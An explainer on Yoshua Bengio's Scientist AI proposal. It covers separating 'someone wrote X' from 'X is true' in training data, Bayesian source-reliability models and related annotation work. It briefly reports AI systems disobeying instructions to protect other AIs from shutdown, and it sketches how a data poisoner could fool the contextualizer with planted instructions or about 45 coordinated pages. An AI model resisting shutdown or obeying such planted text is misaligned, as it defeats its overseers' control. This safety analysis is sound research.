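# Separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true" to keep a predictor from speaking as the people it models

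## Why text predictors speak as characters, and the proposed remedy

Separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true" is an AI safety proposal for how to prepare an AI system's training text and what to ask the system after training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. People write with aims, make mistakes and sometimes lie, and a good predictor of their text reproduces all of this. The proposal would present nearly every piece of training text as a record that a source made a statement. The system would have to estimate separately how likely the statement is to be true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has developed the idea furthest, as part of a design called Scientist AI that his Montreal non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build.

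### Predicting a text means guessing its writer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it puts out a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training and the one with the most text, developers run the model over a huge body of writing and adjust its parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, they lower the sum

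$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in this sum refers to truth. A correct guess about the next word of a falsehood lowers it just as much as a correct guess about the next word of a theorem.

Suppose a post on a health forum begins, "Doctors won't tell you this, but a copper bracelet cures migraine. I've seen it work forty times." A good guess about the sort of person who writes like this helps predict the next lines far more than the medical facts about copper do. The most likely continuation is more of the same, such as another testimonial, a jab at the drug companies, or perhaps a link to a shop. A model that predicted a review of the evidence on migraine would be a worse predictor, because posts like this one rarely continue that way.

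Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten posters on this forum is a quack and the other nine are careful. That one in ten is a *prior*, a probability held before looking at the evidence. Suppose also that a quack is fifty times as likely as a careful poster to open with those two sentences. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by fifty, which gives 50 to 9, or about an 85% chance that a quack is writing. This updated probability is the *posterior*. The kind of person behind the post is a *latent variable*, something nobody observes directly and one infers from what it helps to explain. If quacks go on to praise copper in 95% of such posts and careful posters do so in 5%, the chance that the next sentence praises copper is a little over 80%.

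Nobody programs this calculation into a language model, but training pushes the model's predictions toward agreeing with it, because predictions that agree score better on the sum above.

The second latent variable in the example is whether copper bracelets cure migraine. The post is strong evidence about its author but almost no evidence about the bracelets, since a quack would write it whether or not they work. An ordinary language model continues the post according to who the author is likely to be, so it will praise copper about 80% of the time even if the rest of its training text supports a probability near zero that the bracelets work. Making the model more capable doesn't help, because a better predictor imitates quacks more accurately.

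Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on documents by many different people learns to infer from a text the beliefs and goals of whoever plausibly wrote it. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared the trained network to a simulator and the speakers in its output to the things it simulates, so a speaker can have goals that the network lacks. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors treated chatbot conversation as role play in *Role play with large language models* (2023). We can call all of these speakers *characters*, meaning speakers, real or invented, whose aims and way of talking a text predictor has learned to reproduce.

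These documents are now historical, since developers have greatly expanded the training that comes after pretraining, but the core of their account still appears in current writing. Bengio, who also proposed the remedy, points out in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that people pursuing goals wrote the training text, and that "the patterns the model implicitly reproduces carry those goals with them."

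It is less clear how much of the trouble with current systems comes from imitation. After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and can also give a system goals. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in spring 2026, was a little surprised that he emphasized pretraining, given how hard companies work to build agents with explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both. His reason for still worrying about imitation was "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey their instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He argued that protecting others like oneself is very human, and that it is hard to see what reward it earns.

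That argument works by elimination and is not especially strong. In the September essay, Bengio himself writes that reward-seeking leads agents to collaborate whenever their goals overlap, which might also explain some peer-preservation. The cause matters because separating claims from their truth acts on imitation. For goals that arise from reward, the Scientist AI design has another rule, *consequence invariance*, under which training never favours a model because of the effects its answers would have on the world.

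### Record the utterance, infer the truth, ask about the truth

Developers convert the quack's post, "a copper bracelet cures migraine", into a record that a certain user wrote those words on a certain forum and date, and they train the system on this record instead of the bare words. The conversion is called *contextualization*. The record is a *communication act*, and it is true even though its content is false. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth but did write it. Developers reserve a second form of words, *factual syntax*, for claims about the world itself. These are either things they have verified, such as measurements, program outputs and checked proofs, or hypotheses whose truth the system must estimate. During training, the system has to explain why the user wrote the post.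 One candidate explanation is that a copper bracelet cures migraine, and another might be that the user sells bracelets. Afterwards, anyone can ask in factual syntax how probable it is that a copper bracelet cures migraine, and the system returns a probability.

The proposed model can still predict what a quack would write. In a talk on the design, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that a query of the form "somebody would say X" returns what an ordinary language model would return, which is what a person would write. The model must keep this ability because it could not explain quacks' posts if it could not predict them. The safety claim covers only queries in factual syntax, which ask whether X is true. The model may represent characters as long as they don't influence its answers to those queries.

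Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for benefit by imagining an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Every copy makes the problem worse and harder to repair for an ordinary model, but gives a model trained on contextualized data one more fact about the people who write such things. The flat Earth is an easy case because, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours, there is a better explanation of the posts, one that fits everything else we know about the planet. He conceded that on many questions people care about, such as history, politics or what other people want, there are usually only communication acts to go on, and they often contradict each other.

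The Scientist AI design requires separating things someone said from things someone has independently checked, and nearly all the training data falls into the first group. Most of the data is not labeled true or false. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) misreads the design when it describes Scientist AI as built on demonstrably true and false statements. That would require somebody to sort the internet into truths and falsehoods before training began, which would make the proposal unworkable.

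### From the 2025 proposal to the formal paper

The programme began in February 2025 with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, in which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the autonomous agents that the leading companies were building. The paper, which has no equations, describes a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, each with an explicit measure of its own uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues wanted the system to serve as a tool for scientists, a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose, and an aid to building more capable AI safely. Their summary calls for training an AI to "scientifically explain human behavior rather than imitate it", and the present topic developed from that idea.

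In a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI put online in November 2025, Bengio described a way to prepare data for that aim, which he called "truthification". The text that companies already use to train frontier models would be rewritten so that every resulting statement is true, if only because it now reports that someone said something. He also described how "X is true" could be treated as one possible cause of "someone wrote X", which forces the model to commit to an answer about X even where no verified data exist.

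Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out, when its training may only have taught it to report what a human would say. In the talk, Bengio claimed only that, with enough data and computation, the proposed system might withhold information but would not be confidently wrong about what can be deduced. He did not claim to solve ELK. His narrower claim could be enough for a guardrail, since an operator can block any action that the system fails to clear. When an audience member asked which part might prove hardest, he named the chance that the meaning of the latent statements drifts, so that "X is true" no longer means what those words ordinarily mean.

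By March 2026 the procedure had its present name, contextualization, which is used in the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues. The name is better than the earlier one because the process adds a source and a setting but does nothing to make the content truthful. The overview is non-technical, and its main addition is a clear account of why raw text is a problem. Writers have purposes, so a predictor learns how people pursue goals through language. Writers are also often wrong, so a predictor learns to reproduce confident error. The overview also suggests limiting public users to factual queries and forbidding questions about how agents behave. Its example of a question to forbid asks what, "factually", an expert chemist would do in the user's position to synthesize LSD. Although this is worded as a question about the world, it still leads the predictor to speak as a character.

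In July 2026, LawZero (2026) released the formal paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). It defines the two kinds of statement, the network that returns probabilities (the Predictor) and the generator that proposes explanations (the Explainer). Whenever a communication act asserts X, the paper requires the truth of X to be among the latent variables used to explain it, which was only an option in the talk.

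The central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with probability above a chosen safety threshold, even when deployed behind a guardrail. If all possible Predictors are grouped into bands by their score on the training objective, this chance is at most the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and the factor by which training could inflate that share. The authors prove this bound under a condition on how far training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors. They argue that both quantities are small but do not prove it.

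Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization, the separation of "someone wrote X" from "X is true", as a set of requirements, without a completed algorithm for carrying it out. They assume that factual explanations will tend to prevail over other explanations of the same text, because one fact can compactly account for what many sources say. They also assume that the distinction will carry over to subjects where the training data contain no verified facts. They acknowledge that their framework does not establish these assumptions and that experiments must validate them.

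### What exists in late 2026

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff, according to Patriquin. Later that month Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components of the system. In September the governments of Canada and Germany committed C$300 million, which will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

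LawZero has money and people, but it has not yet published results from a model trained on contextualized data. In late November 2026 its research page listed three papers. Two are the February 2025 proposal and the March 2026 overview. The third reports experiments on a different subject, whether existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances to their own internal activations. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems as the first use.

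### Three questions the proposal has to answer

A network trained on such records may not learn the distinction. Developers can put "a user wrote that" in front of every sentence in the training data, but the label has no effect unless the network's predictions come to depend on it in the right way. Whether they do is an empirical question. Some experiments on ordinary language models already provide relevant evidence, but nobody at LawZero has reported one that would settle it.

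Even if the network learns the distinction, its answers might still come from a character. It could treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" quite differently and still give "X is true" the probability that a well-informed, trusted speaker would assert X. On most questions, that probability would be close to the probability that X is true, so no one would notice the difference. But the answers would be wrong wherever such speakers are wrong. Bengio's worry about drifting meanings is part of this problem, as is most of the philosophical difficulty.

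Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would use the same raw data as companies use now and that much of the existing toolbox would carry over. But somebody has to attribute the text, verified facts are scarce, and explaining each statement takes more computation than only continuing it. According to the episode description on the podcast directory Brapodd, critics worry that frontier systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

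## Turning text into records of who said what

Training data for the Scientist AI has to be sorted before training starts, when there is no Scientist AI to help. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the sorted data but offer no completed algorithm for producing it. Such an algorithm would have to split each document into utterances and work out who made each one, where and when. It would then have to decide whether each utterance qualifies for factual syntax or stays a communication act, and record it accordingly.

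### Two kinds of record

In the paper's definition, a dataset is contextualized when the syntax of every record marks it as either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, with metadata for the source, venue and time, and may flag the utterance as a claim about the world. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as factual is treated as a communication act by default. In his 2025 talk, Bengio treated both tweets and the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

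Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the two forms should be very easy for the network to tell apart. The factual marker would also be easy to copy, so the program would have to catch forum posts that contain it. Otherwise anyone could get a claim treated as fact by typing it in the right format.

In the paper's example of a communication act, the Flat Earth Society claimed in its 2025 FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record is only that the society made this claim. Falling objects near the ground do accelerate at about that rate, so a laboratory's reading of 9.8 could enter the same dataset as a factual observation. The two records don't contradict each other. The Predictor has to infer that ordinary gravity explains the laboratory's reading, and that gravity plus some facts about the society explains the FAQ.

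Bengio and colleagues call "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" invalid statements, because neither describes a property of the world that is either true or false. Adding a speaker fixes this, since it is either true or false that Yoshua uttered "Hello!". The paper rewrites the sentence about red in two ways. In one place, Bengio said red is the best color, and in another, he prefers red to other colors. The second version infers his taste from his words, but he might have praised red only to please a child. The paper lists people's thoughts and intentions among the things nobody can observe, so by its own rules the preference should be a latent variable.

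Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar slip. Their example of a verifiable record is that an engineering team calculated a satellite's trajectory in its report using Newtonian mechanics. A reader of the report can verify only that the team described its calculation that way. Both slips are easy to fix, but the people who designed the scheme made them in short illustrative examples. A program that converts billions of sentences will have a chance to make the same mistake in most of them.

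### One paragraph of news, record by record

Consider an invented news item, written by Dana Price and published by the *Harlow Gazette* on Wednesday, 9 September 2026:

> Harlow's water is safe to drink, Mayor Ruth Adler told reporters on Tuesday. "The plant manager called me and said, 'We fixed the filter on Sunday,'" she added. A plant employee who asked not to be named said the filter was still failing. Complaints about the water have risen 40% since May, according to the city.

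Strictly speaking, Price is the source of all four sentences, including the first, where she reports what Adler said. The program has only the *Gazette*'s page, so it has statements by Adler and everyone else only as Price reported them.

| Part of the story | Record (each from Price, *Harlow Gazette*, 9 September 2026) | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor's assurance | Price wrote that Adler told reporters on 8 September that Harlow's water is safe to drink. | Whether Adler said it; whether the water is safe |
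| The quotation inside a quotation | Price wrote that Adler said that the plant manager told her, "We fixed the filter on Sunday." | Whether Adler said it; whether the manager told her so; whether the staff fixed the filter |
| The anonymous source | Price wrote that an unnamed person, whom she describes as a plant employee, said the filter was still failing. | Whether this person exists and works at the plant; whether they said it; whether the filter was failing |
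| The statistic | Price wrote that the city said complaints have risen 40% since May. | Whether the city said it; whether complaints rose by that much |

None of the four records is in factual syntax. That is normal for a news story, even one in which every word is true.

The inner quotation also contains words whose meaning depends on who speaks and when. "We" presumably means the plant's staff. "Sunday" is probably 6 September, but Price doesn't report when the manager called, and if he called the week before, he meant 30 August. A program that fills in "6 September" records a guess as an observation. It would be safer to keep the manager's words as quoted and treat the date as another thing to infer.

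Developers would probably shorten these chains and name Adler as the speaker. This rarely does harm when a careful newspaper quotes someone directly. But the shorter record treats Price's claim about Adler as a fact, and a shortened record of a fabricated interview would describe something that never happened. The paper's definition covers one agent uttering something and has no rule for speech inside speech, so each implementer will have to choose one.

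The statistic could also qualify for factual syntax as the output of an executed program. Suppose the developers obtain the city's complaint log and run a script that counts 120 entries for May and 168 for August. That count would qualify, but each entry is still only a resident's complaint, and residents may be complaining more because of what they read in the *Gazette*.

Attribution also separates what someone said from what is true, which adding background to a text doesn't do by itself. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), an account of another team's foundation model, describes training data annotated with factual anchors such as time and place, reasoning structures, and what it calls cognitive intent. Tagging Price's story with "Harlow, September 2026" would help a model connect it to other events, but "the water is safe to drink" would remain a bare sentence in the data unless the annotation also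 distinguished Adler's claim from fact.

### Sentences that are hard to file

The employee wrote "still", taking for granted that the filter was failing earlier. Linguists call this a *presupposition*, something a speaker treats as settled without asserting it. A program that lists only what people assert will miss it.

The program's own wording can also presuppose that a claim is true. Suppose Price had written that the manager admitted the filter had failed. Nobody can admit something that isn't so, so the record "the manager admitted that the filter had failed" is true only if the filter did fail. The program would have filed the sentence as a communication act but still put its content into the data as true. "Discovered", "revealed" and "pointed out" work the same way. The record needs a neutral verb such as "said", and "admitted" has to stay inside Price's quoted text.

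Irony causes less trouble than one might expect. A resident who posts "Lovely water again today" above a photograph of a brown glass isn't claiming that the water is lovely. If the program flags the literal meaning as her claim, the Explainer has to consider that the water is lovely as one possible reason for the post, but it can still reject that explanation and settle on sarcasm. It can't do this if the program paraphrases the post as "a resident praised the water".

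Fiction raises a different question because its sentences can be true in a story without being true of the world. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) presents a dataset that separates several types of truth. It classes "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as a fictional truth and the boiling point of water as an empirical one. A contextualizer can record the sentences of *The Lord of the Rings* as things Tolkien wrote, and anyone who wants the fictional truth can ask what happens in the novel. Historical novels are harder because they mix fact with invention. Napoleon did invade Russia in 1812, but Pierre Bezukhov, whom Tolstoy places at the Battle of Borodino in *War and Peace*, never existed. If the program marks the whole novel as invention, the model learns nothing from it about the war, but if it marks the narrator's sentences as ordinary claims, Tolstoy seems to be claiming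 that Pierre was real.

The definition also requires a named agent, and much text has none. Hundreds of people may have edited an encyclopedia article, a legislature passes a law as a body, and many web pages show neither an author nor a date. The program can name the website as the source and use the download date as the latest possible time of writing, without inventing anything. Text written by an AI system has too many candidates: the system that composed it, the person who asked for it, and the site that published it. Often readers can't tell from the page that an AI system was involved. "Posted" is a safer verb than "wrote", because it stays true whoever composed the words. If the program records "wrote", the model will draw conclusions about a person's beliefs from sentences the person may never have read.

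Computer code can supply both claims and facts. A file in a public repository is something a programmer wrote, and a comment in it such as "returns the list in sorted order" is a claim that may be false. Running the file produces a factual observation, but only about the program. If a climate simulation prints 3.1 degrees of warming, the fact is that this program, with these inputs, printed 3.1. Recording in factual syntax that the planet will warm by 3.1 degrees would treat the modellers' assumptions as measurements.

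### Moral claims

Bengio and colleagues take up the philosophical objection that the program seems to settle an open question in ethics however it processes a sentence like "torture is wrong". Treating the sentence as true or false assumes that moral claims have truth values, which some philosophers deny. Treating it as neither assumes *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral sentences express attitudes and so can't be true or false.

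The authors reply that the record states only that a certain person said "torture is wrong". Everyone agrees that the record is either true or false, whatever they think about ethics. The authors add that their accuracy argument covers only claims with a determinate truth value, and that even if moral claims have one, nothing guarantees that the system will converge on the right one.

This works as a defence of the record, but the same objection returns when the program decides whether to flag an utterance as a claim about the world, which the definition also allows. The design requires the truth of any asserted claim to be one of the latent variables that explain the assertion. If the program flags someone's statement that "torture is wrong" as a claim, the model must therefore assign a probability to torture being wrong, and a non-cognitivist will object that there is nothing to assign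 a probability to. If the program leaves the flag off, anyone who believes in moral truth will object that the model has no variable for it.

Developers could replace the moral question of whether an act is ethical with the empirical question of whether people consider it ethical. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does something like this when it counts behaviour, such as giving a jury correct information, as an ethical truth if people generally recognize it as ethical. That label is workable, but it measures what people approve of, which has sometimes included terrible things.

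LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail on other AI systems, may be able to avoid the problem. When an audience member asked Bengio how such a system could know about human values, he answered that people should decide what is right and wrong as a society, hopefully in a democracy. The guardrail would then estimate only whether an action causes a harm that people have already described, such as a death or a power cut, and whether someone dies is true or false under any theory of ethics.

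### Older ways of marking whose truth it is

The AI researcher John McCarthy proposed a notation for this distinction in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993). Its basic relation, $\mathrm{ist}(c, p)$, means that the proposition $p$ is true in the context $c$. For example, Holmes is a detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, but in the context of American legal history he is a Supreme Court justice whose mother's maiden name was Jackson. Conan Doyle never gave the detective's mother a maiden name, so she has none in the context of the stories, and a program that reasons with contexts won't assign her "Jackson".

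To get a truth out of its context, a program needs a rule that relates what holds in that context to what holds in a wider one. *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)* (McCarthy and Buvac, 1997) calls such a rule a lifting formula. For Harlow, the rule might be that whatever the city's water laboratory reports about bacteria is true. Somebody has to write and defend these rules. Scientist AI would replace them with learned probabilities, so that the laboratory's reports would be strong evidence but not certain.

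A communication act commits its writer to less than $\mathrm{ist}(c, p)$ does. In most logics of context, if $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" both hold in a context, so does $q$. But Adler might say that the filter works, and that if it works the water is safe, without ever saying that the water is safe. She might also believe none of it. So we can't add logical consequences to a dataset of utterances the way we can to a context.

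FactBank comes closer to the clerical work that contextualization needs. *FactBank 1.0* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) contains 208 news documents, more than 77,000 tokens in all, in which annotators labelled how factual each event is. The labels mark whether an event happened and whether that is certain, probable or possible, and one more label covers a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit. Each label belongs to a particular source, and sources can nest, as they do in Price's story. In one news report, the son of former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević says that someone murdered his father. The murder gets one label for the journalist and a separate one for the son as the journalist presents him.

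About a third of the judgements in FactBank (4,607 of 13,460) carry the label for a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit. That label is the closest the corpus has to "someone said this, and the writer isn't vouching for it". Ordinary readers apply it differently. When groups of ten crowd workers labelled 642 FactBank sentences, six or more chose the same label for 500 of them (about 78%). Their labels agreed with FactBank's at a *kappa* of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but for the uncommitted label kappa was only 0.06.

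A likely reason is that FactBank's annotators went by the wording alone, while the crowd workers drew on what they knew of the world. If a newspaper reports that a company said its profits were up, the wording doesn't commit the newspaper to the claim, but most readers will conclude that profits were up without noticing that they have made an inference. Anyone who hires people to check a contextualizer's output will have to train them not to do this.

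Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *Assessing the Factuality Degree of Events in Text*, automated the labelling with a program called De Facto and tested it against FactBank. Most later work predicts only the author's own view of an event, which is the easier half of the task. BERT, an early Google language model, did well on most standard datasets, but it relied on surface patterns that happen to go with certain labels. It failed on sentences that require understanding the speaker's purpose, such as "John thinks he knows better than the doctors", which implies that he doesn't. Today's models are far stronger than BERT and may well make fewer such mistakes, but LawZero has published no error rate for contextualization, and Bengio and colleagues list validating its metrics as future work. Judging by the crowd workers' figures, anyone who measures the error rate will probably first have to settle what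 the right answers are.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

The paper lets the pipeline's designers decide whether to give some scientific statements a factual meaning. This leaves them free to include statements that don't meet the paper's own definition of a verified fact. One of its examples of a fact fit for factual syntax is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a theory that explains a great many measurements, not a measured value, a program's output or a proven theorem. Elsewhere, the paper recommends recording scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system isn't bound to the current consensus. Treating this sentence as a fact would do no damage because it is true, but a committee of astronomers in 1500 would have treated the opposite sentence as a fact with equal confidence.

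Measurements pose a similar problem. In the proposal, observations from medical studies and replicated experiments are expected to be among the factual records. But most such observations reach the public in scientific papers, and in his talk Bengio classes the claims in those papers as communication. The two positions are compatible if a trial's original data file counts as measurement and the article about it counts as communication. Someone then has to vouch for the file, because researchers sometimes fabricate data.

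The decision matters because of how the design uses its records. Bengio and colleagues assume that "only true things are observed", and they define the posterior by conditioning on every record as certain. Suppose the pipeline wrongly promotes a false statement $s$, and let $D$ stand for the rest of the data. The probability of any other hypothesis $h$ becomes

$$P(h \mid D, s) = P(h \mid D)\,\frac{P(s \mid h, D)}{P(s \mid D)}.$$

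If $h$ is $s$ itself, its probability is exactly 1. Any hypothesis that rules out $s$ gets a probability of 0, and later evidence cannot raise it.

In the Harlow story, let $s$ be the statement that the staff fixed the filter, and suppose that the model treats $s$ as certain although it is false. If a laboratory later finds bacteria in the water, the model has to attribute them to a contaminated sample or some second fault. The mistake also distorts the model's estimates of people's honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model had considered the anonymous employee 95% likely to be honest. After a real repair, an honest employee would mistakenly report a failing filter only 1% of the time, while a dishonest one would report it half the time. Because the model treats the repair as certain, the employee's statement cuts the probability of honesty from 95% to about 28%. The model now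 assigns a low probability of honesty to the one person in the story who was right, and it will give less weight to whatever else that person said.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the pipeline files a genuine laboratory reading as "the laboratory stated that", the model can recover most of the reading's value by learning that the laboratory is reliable. This is the best argument for the default. But the default doesn't protect against records that name the wrong speaker. If the program credits Adler with the employee's words, the model treats it as certain that she said them, and may infer that she contradicts herself.

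Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors. They recommend data-quality checks, and more uncertainty and abstention where safety is at stake. The error rate should be specified, because even one error in ten thousand would put a million false records into a corpus of ten billion. The extra caution has to come from outside the posterior, which contains no term for a mistaken record. The designers could add one by recording only that the pipeline had labelled a sentence as a measurement, and leaving the model to infer whether the sentence is true. The model could then override a wrong label when other evidence contradicted it, but every fact would become more testimony, from the pipeline.

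An attacker who understood this would try to get a falsehood labelled as a fact once, rather than put much effort into flooding the web with it. In his talk, Bengio said that developers must secure the pipeline and make sure that text credited to a web page came from that page. The formal paper concedes that contextualization doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualizer. If the contextualizer is an ordinary language model, it has to read the raw page before claims have been separated from facts, so that separation can't protect it, and the page can contain an instruction to label its contents as instrument readings.

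Developers could leave less open to attack by admitting into factual syntax only proofs that a computer has checked, programs they have run themselves, and logs from instruments they trust. Factual syntax would then cover much of mathematics and physical measurement, but on nearly every other subject the model would have to infer what is true from communication acts alone.

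## Inferring whether a claim is true from who asserts it

Suppose shops sell a supplement for preventing migraine, and let X be the claim that it works. Nobody has run a trial, so a contextualized dataset contains no factual observation about X. It does contain three communication acts: a clinician recommends the supplement on her blog, and two vendors write on their product pages that it works. Scientist AI has to estimate the probability that X is true from these records, which requires a model of the people who wrote them.

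### The claim, the author and the utterance

In this model, X is either true or false, and nobody observes which. Each author has an *author model*, a set of latent variables for what the author believes, how reliable they are and what they want readers to think. The truth of X and the author model together cause the utterance, the only variable recorded in the dataset.

A very simple author model needs two numbers. With probability $m$, the author asserts X for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as having stock to sell. Otherwise, the author asserts X only if they believe it, and their belief is right with probability $r$. Write $a$ for the chance that this author asserts X if it is true, and $b$ for the chance if it is false. Then

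$$a = m + (1-m)\,r, \qquad b = m + (1-m)(1-r).$$

Suppose the clinician has a motive of $m = 0.1$ and a reliability of $r = 8/9$, and each vendor has $m = 0.85$ and $r = 2/3$. (All the numbers about the supplement are invented.) The clinician asserts X with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each vendor asserts X with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to weight sources by their reliability, using the metadata in each record, but they don't commit to any such formula.

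As with the quack on the health forum, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds. If the authors write independently of one another once the truth of X is fixed, it does so once for each author:

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{utterances})}{P(\text{not } X \mid \text{utterances})} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \frac{a_1}{b_1} \times \frac{a_2}{b_2} \times \cdots$$

Each fraction $a_i/b_i$ is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the utterance is if X is true than if it is false. The clinician's ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A vendor's is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. Suppose the prior probability of X is 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The clinician's statement raises the odds to 1.93, a probability of 0.66. The two vendors' statements then raise the odds to 2.15, a probability of 0.68. If the system trusted all three authors as it trusts the clinician, it would multiply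 the prior odds by 4.5 three times and reach a probability of about 0.98.

Making the vendors more knowledgeable would barely change this. A vendor whose judgement was always right but whose motive stayed at 0.85 would assert X with probability 1 if X were true and 0.85 if X were false, a ratio of only 1.18.

A vendor's silence can carry more information than a vendor's praise. If a shop stocks the supplement but makes no claim about migraine, the ratio is 0.05/0.1, or one half, which counts against X much more than an endorsement counts in its favour. However, a dataset of utterances doesn't record silences. The formal framework could represent them using its variables for which statements entered the dataset, but the system would have to work out who could have spoken and didn't.

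Claims can also be evidence about their authors, as they were for the plant employee in Harlow. If a trial later shows that X is false, the system should give less weight to the clinician's other recommendations.

### A hundred pages that repeat the claim

Suppose 100 vendor pages make the claim instead of two. If the vendors wrote independently, the system should multiply by 1.056 a hundred times, for a total factor of 223. Together with the clinician, this raises the probability of X above 0.99. But if all 100 pages copied one supplier's text, the system should count them as a single vendor, and the probability stays near 0.67.

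The system can't determine from contextualization alone which of these is right, because in both cases the dataset contains 100 true records, each with its own website and date. It has to infer whether there was copying, just as it has to infer whether X is true.

If the predictor wrongly assumes independence, its answer also becomes very sensitive to its estimate of the vendors. If vendors would assert a false X with probability 0.94 instead of 0.9, the hundred pages leave the probability of X at 0.85. At 0.96, they lower it to 0.40. Nobody could measure a vendor's honesty precisely enough to choose among 0.9, 0.94 and 0.96.

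LawZero's example of an internet flooded with "the Earth is flat" depends on the same point. Fornasiere and colleagues expect such a flood to pass "without necessarily affecting" the model's own view, but it could affect that view if the model treated the posts as independent. Suppose measurements have cut the odds of a flat Earth to one in a trillion, and each new post has the vendors' ratio of 1.056. Such a model would reach even odds after a little over 500 posts.

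A system that allows for coordination does far better. Suppose it gives a 1% prior probability to a campaign in which every outlet asserts the claim whether or not it is true. When $n$ outlets all assert it, their combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.95^{\,n}}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9^{\,n}}.$$

This rises to about 5.8 at 45 outlets, then falls to 1.6 at 100 and almost exactly 1 at 200. It falls because so many outlets are very unlikely to agree by chance, so the campaign becomes the better explanation, and a campaign is no evidence about the shape of the Earth.

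So the flat-Earth claim is right, but the protection comes from the author model and the measurements, which the format of the records only makes it possible to use. A factor of 5.8 leaves odds of one in a trillion negligible, but on the supplement question, where there are no measurements, it raises the probability from the clinician's 0.66 to 0.92. A sensible attacker would choose a question like that one, stop at about 45 pages, and make them look unrelated. Bengio and colleagues say only that contextualization partially mitigates data poisoning, and their analysis excludes deliberate manipulation of which data get selected.

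### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

In the example, someone supplied the error rates. A real system has to estimate them from the same utterances it uses to judge the claims. This sounds circular, because a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it.

The standard way to handle this circle is older than the web. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), considered patient records in which several clinicians had recorded the same facts and sometimes disagreed, with no way to look up the right answer. Their method alternates between two calculations. For yes-or-no claims it starts with a rough probability $p_d$ that each claim $d$ is true, perhaps the share of sources that assert it. Let $u_{id}$ be 1 if source $i$ asserts claim $d$ and 0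 if not. The method then estimates each source's error rates as if those probabilities were right:

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_d p_d\,u_{id}}{\sum_d p_d}, \qquad b_i = \frac{\sum_d (1-p_d)\,u_{id}}{\sum_d (1-p_d)}.$$

It also resets the prior to the average of the $p_d$. It then applies Bayes' rule to every claim with the new rates to update each $p_d$, and repeats both calculations until the values stop changing. No round can make the observed utterances less probable under the model, but the method may stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

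In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied a related method to 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. In their model, a source with accuracy $A$ gives the true value with probability $A$ and spreads the remaining probability evenly over $n$ false values. Each source then adds $\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$ to the score of the value it supports. In their example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. With $A = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, each page adds 2.7 points, so the American answer scores 10.8 against 5.4, giving it a probability of 0.995. The method then re-estimates each page's accuracy by averaging over every fact the page provides, raising the estimate for the four pages and lowering it for the other two.

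The single accuracy score is a weakness here because it leaves out motive. Dawid and Skene's two error rates can describe a vendor who praises almost everything. If seven in ten supplements work, about 71% of that vendor's praise would be accurate. A true-or-false version of the Google model would convert that accuracy into a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, although the correct ratio is 1.06.

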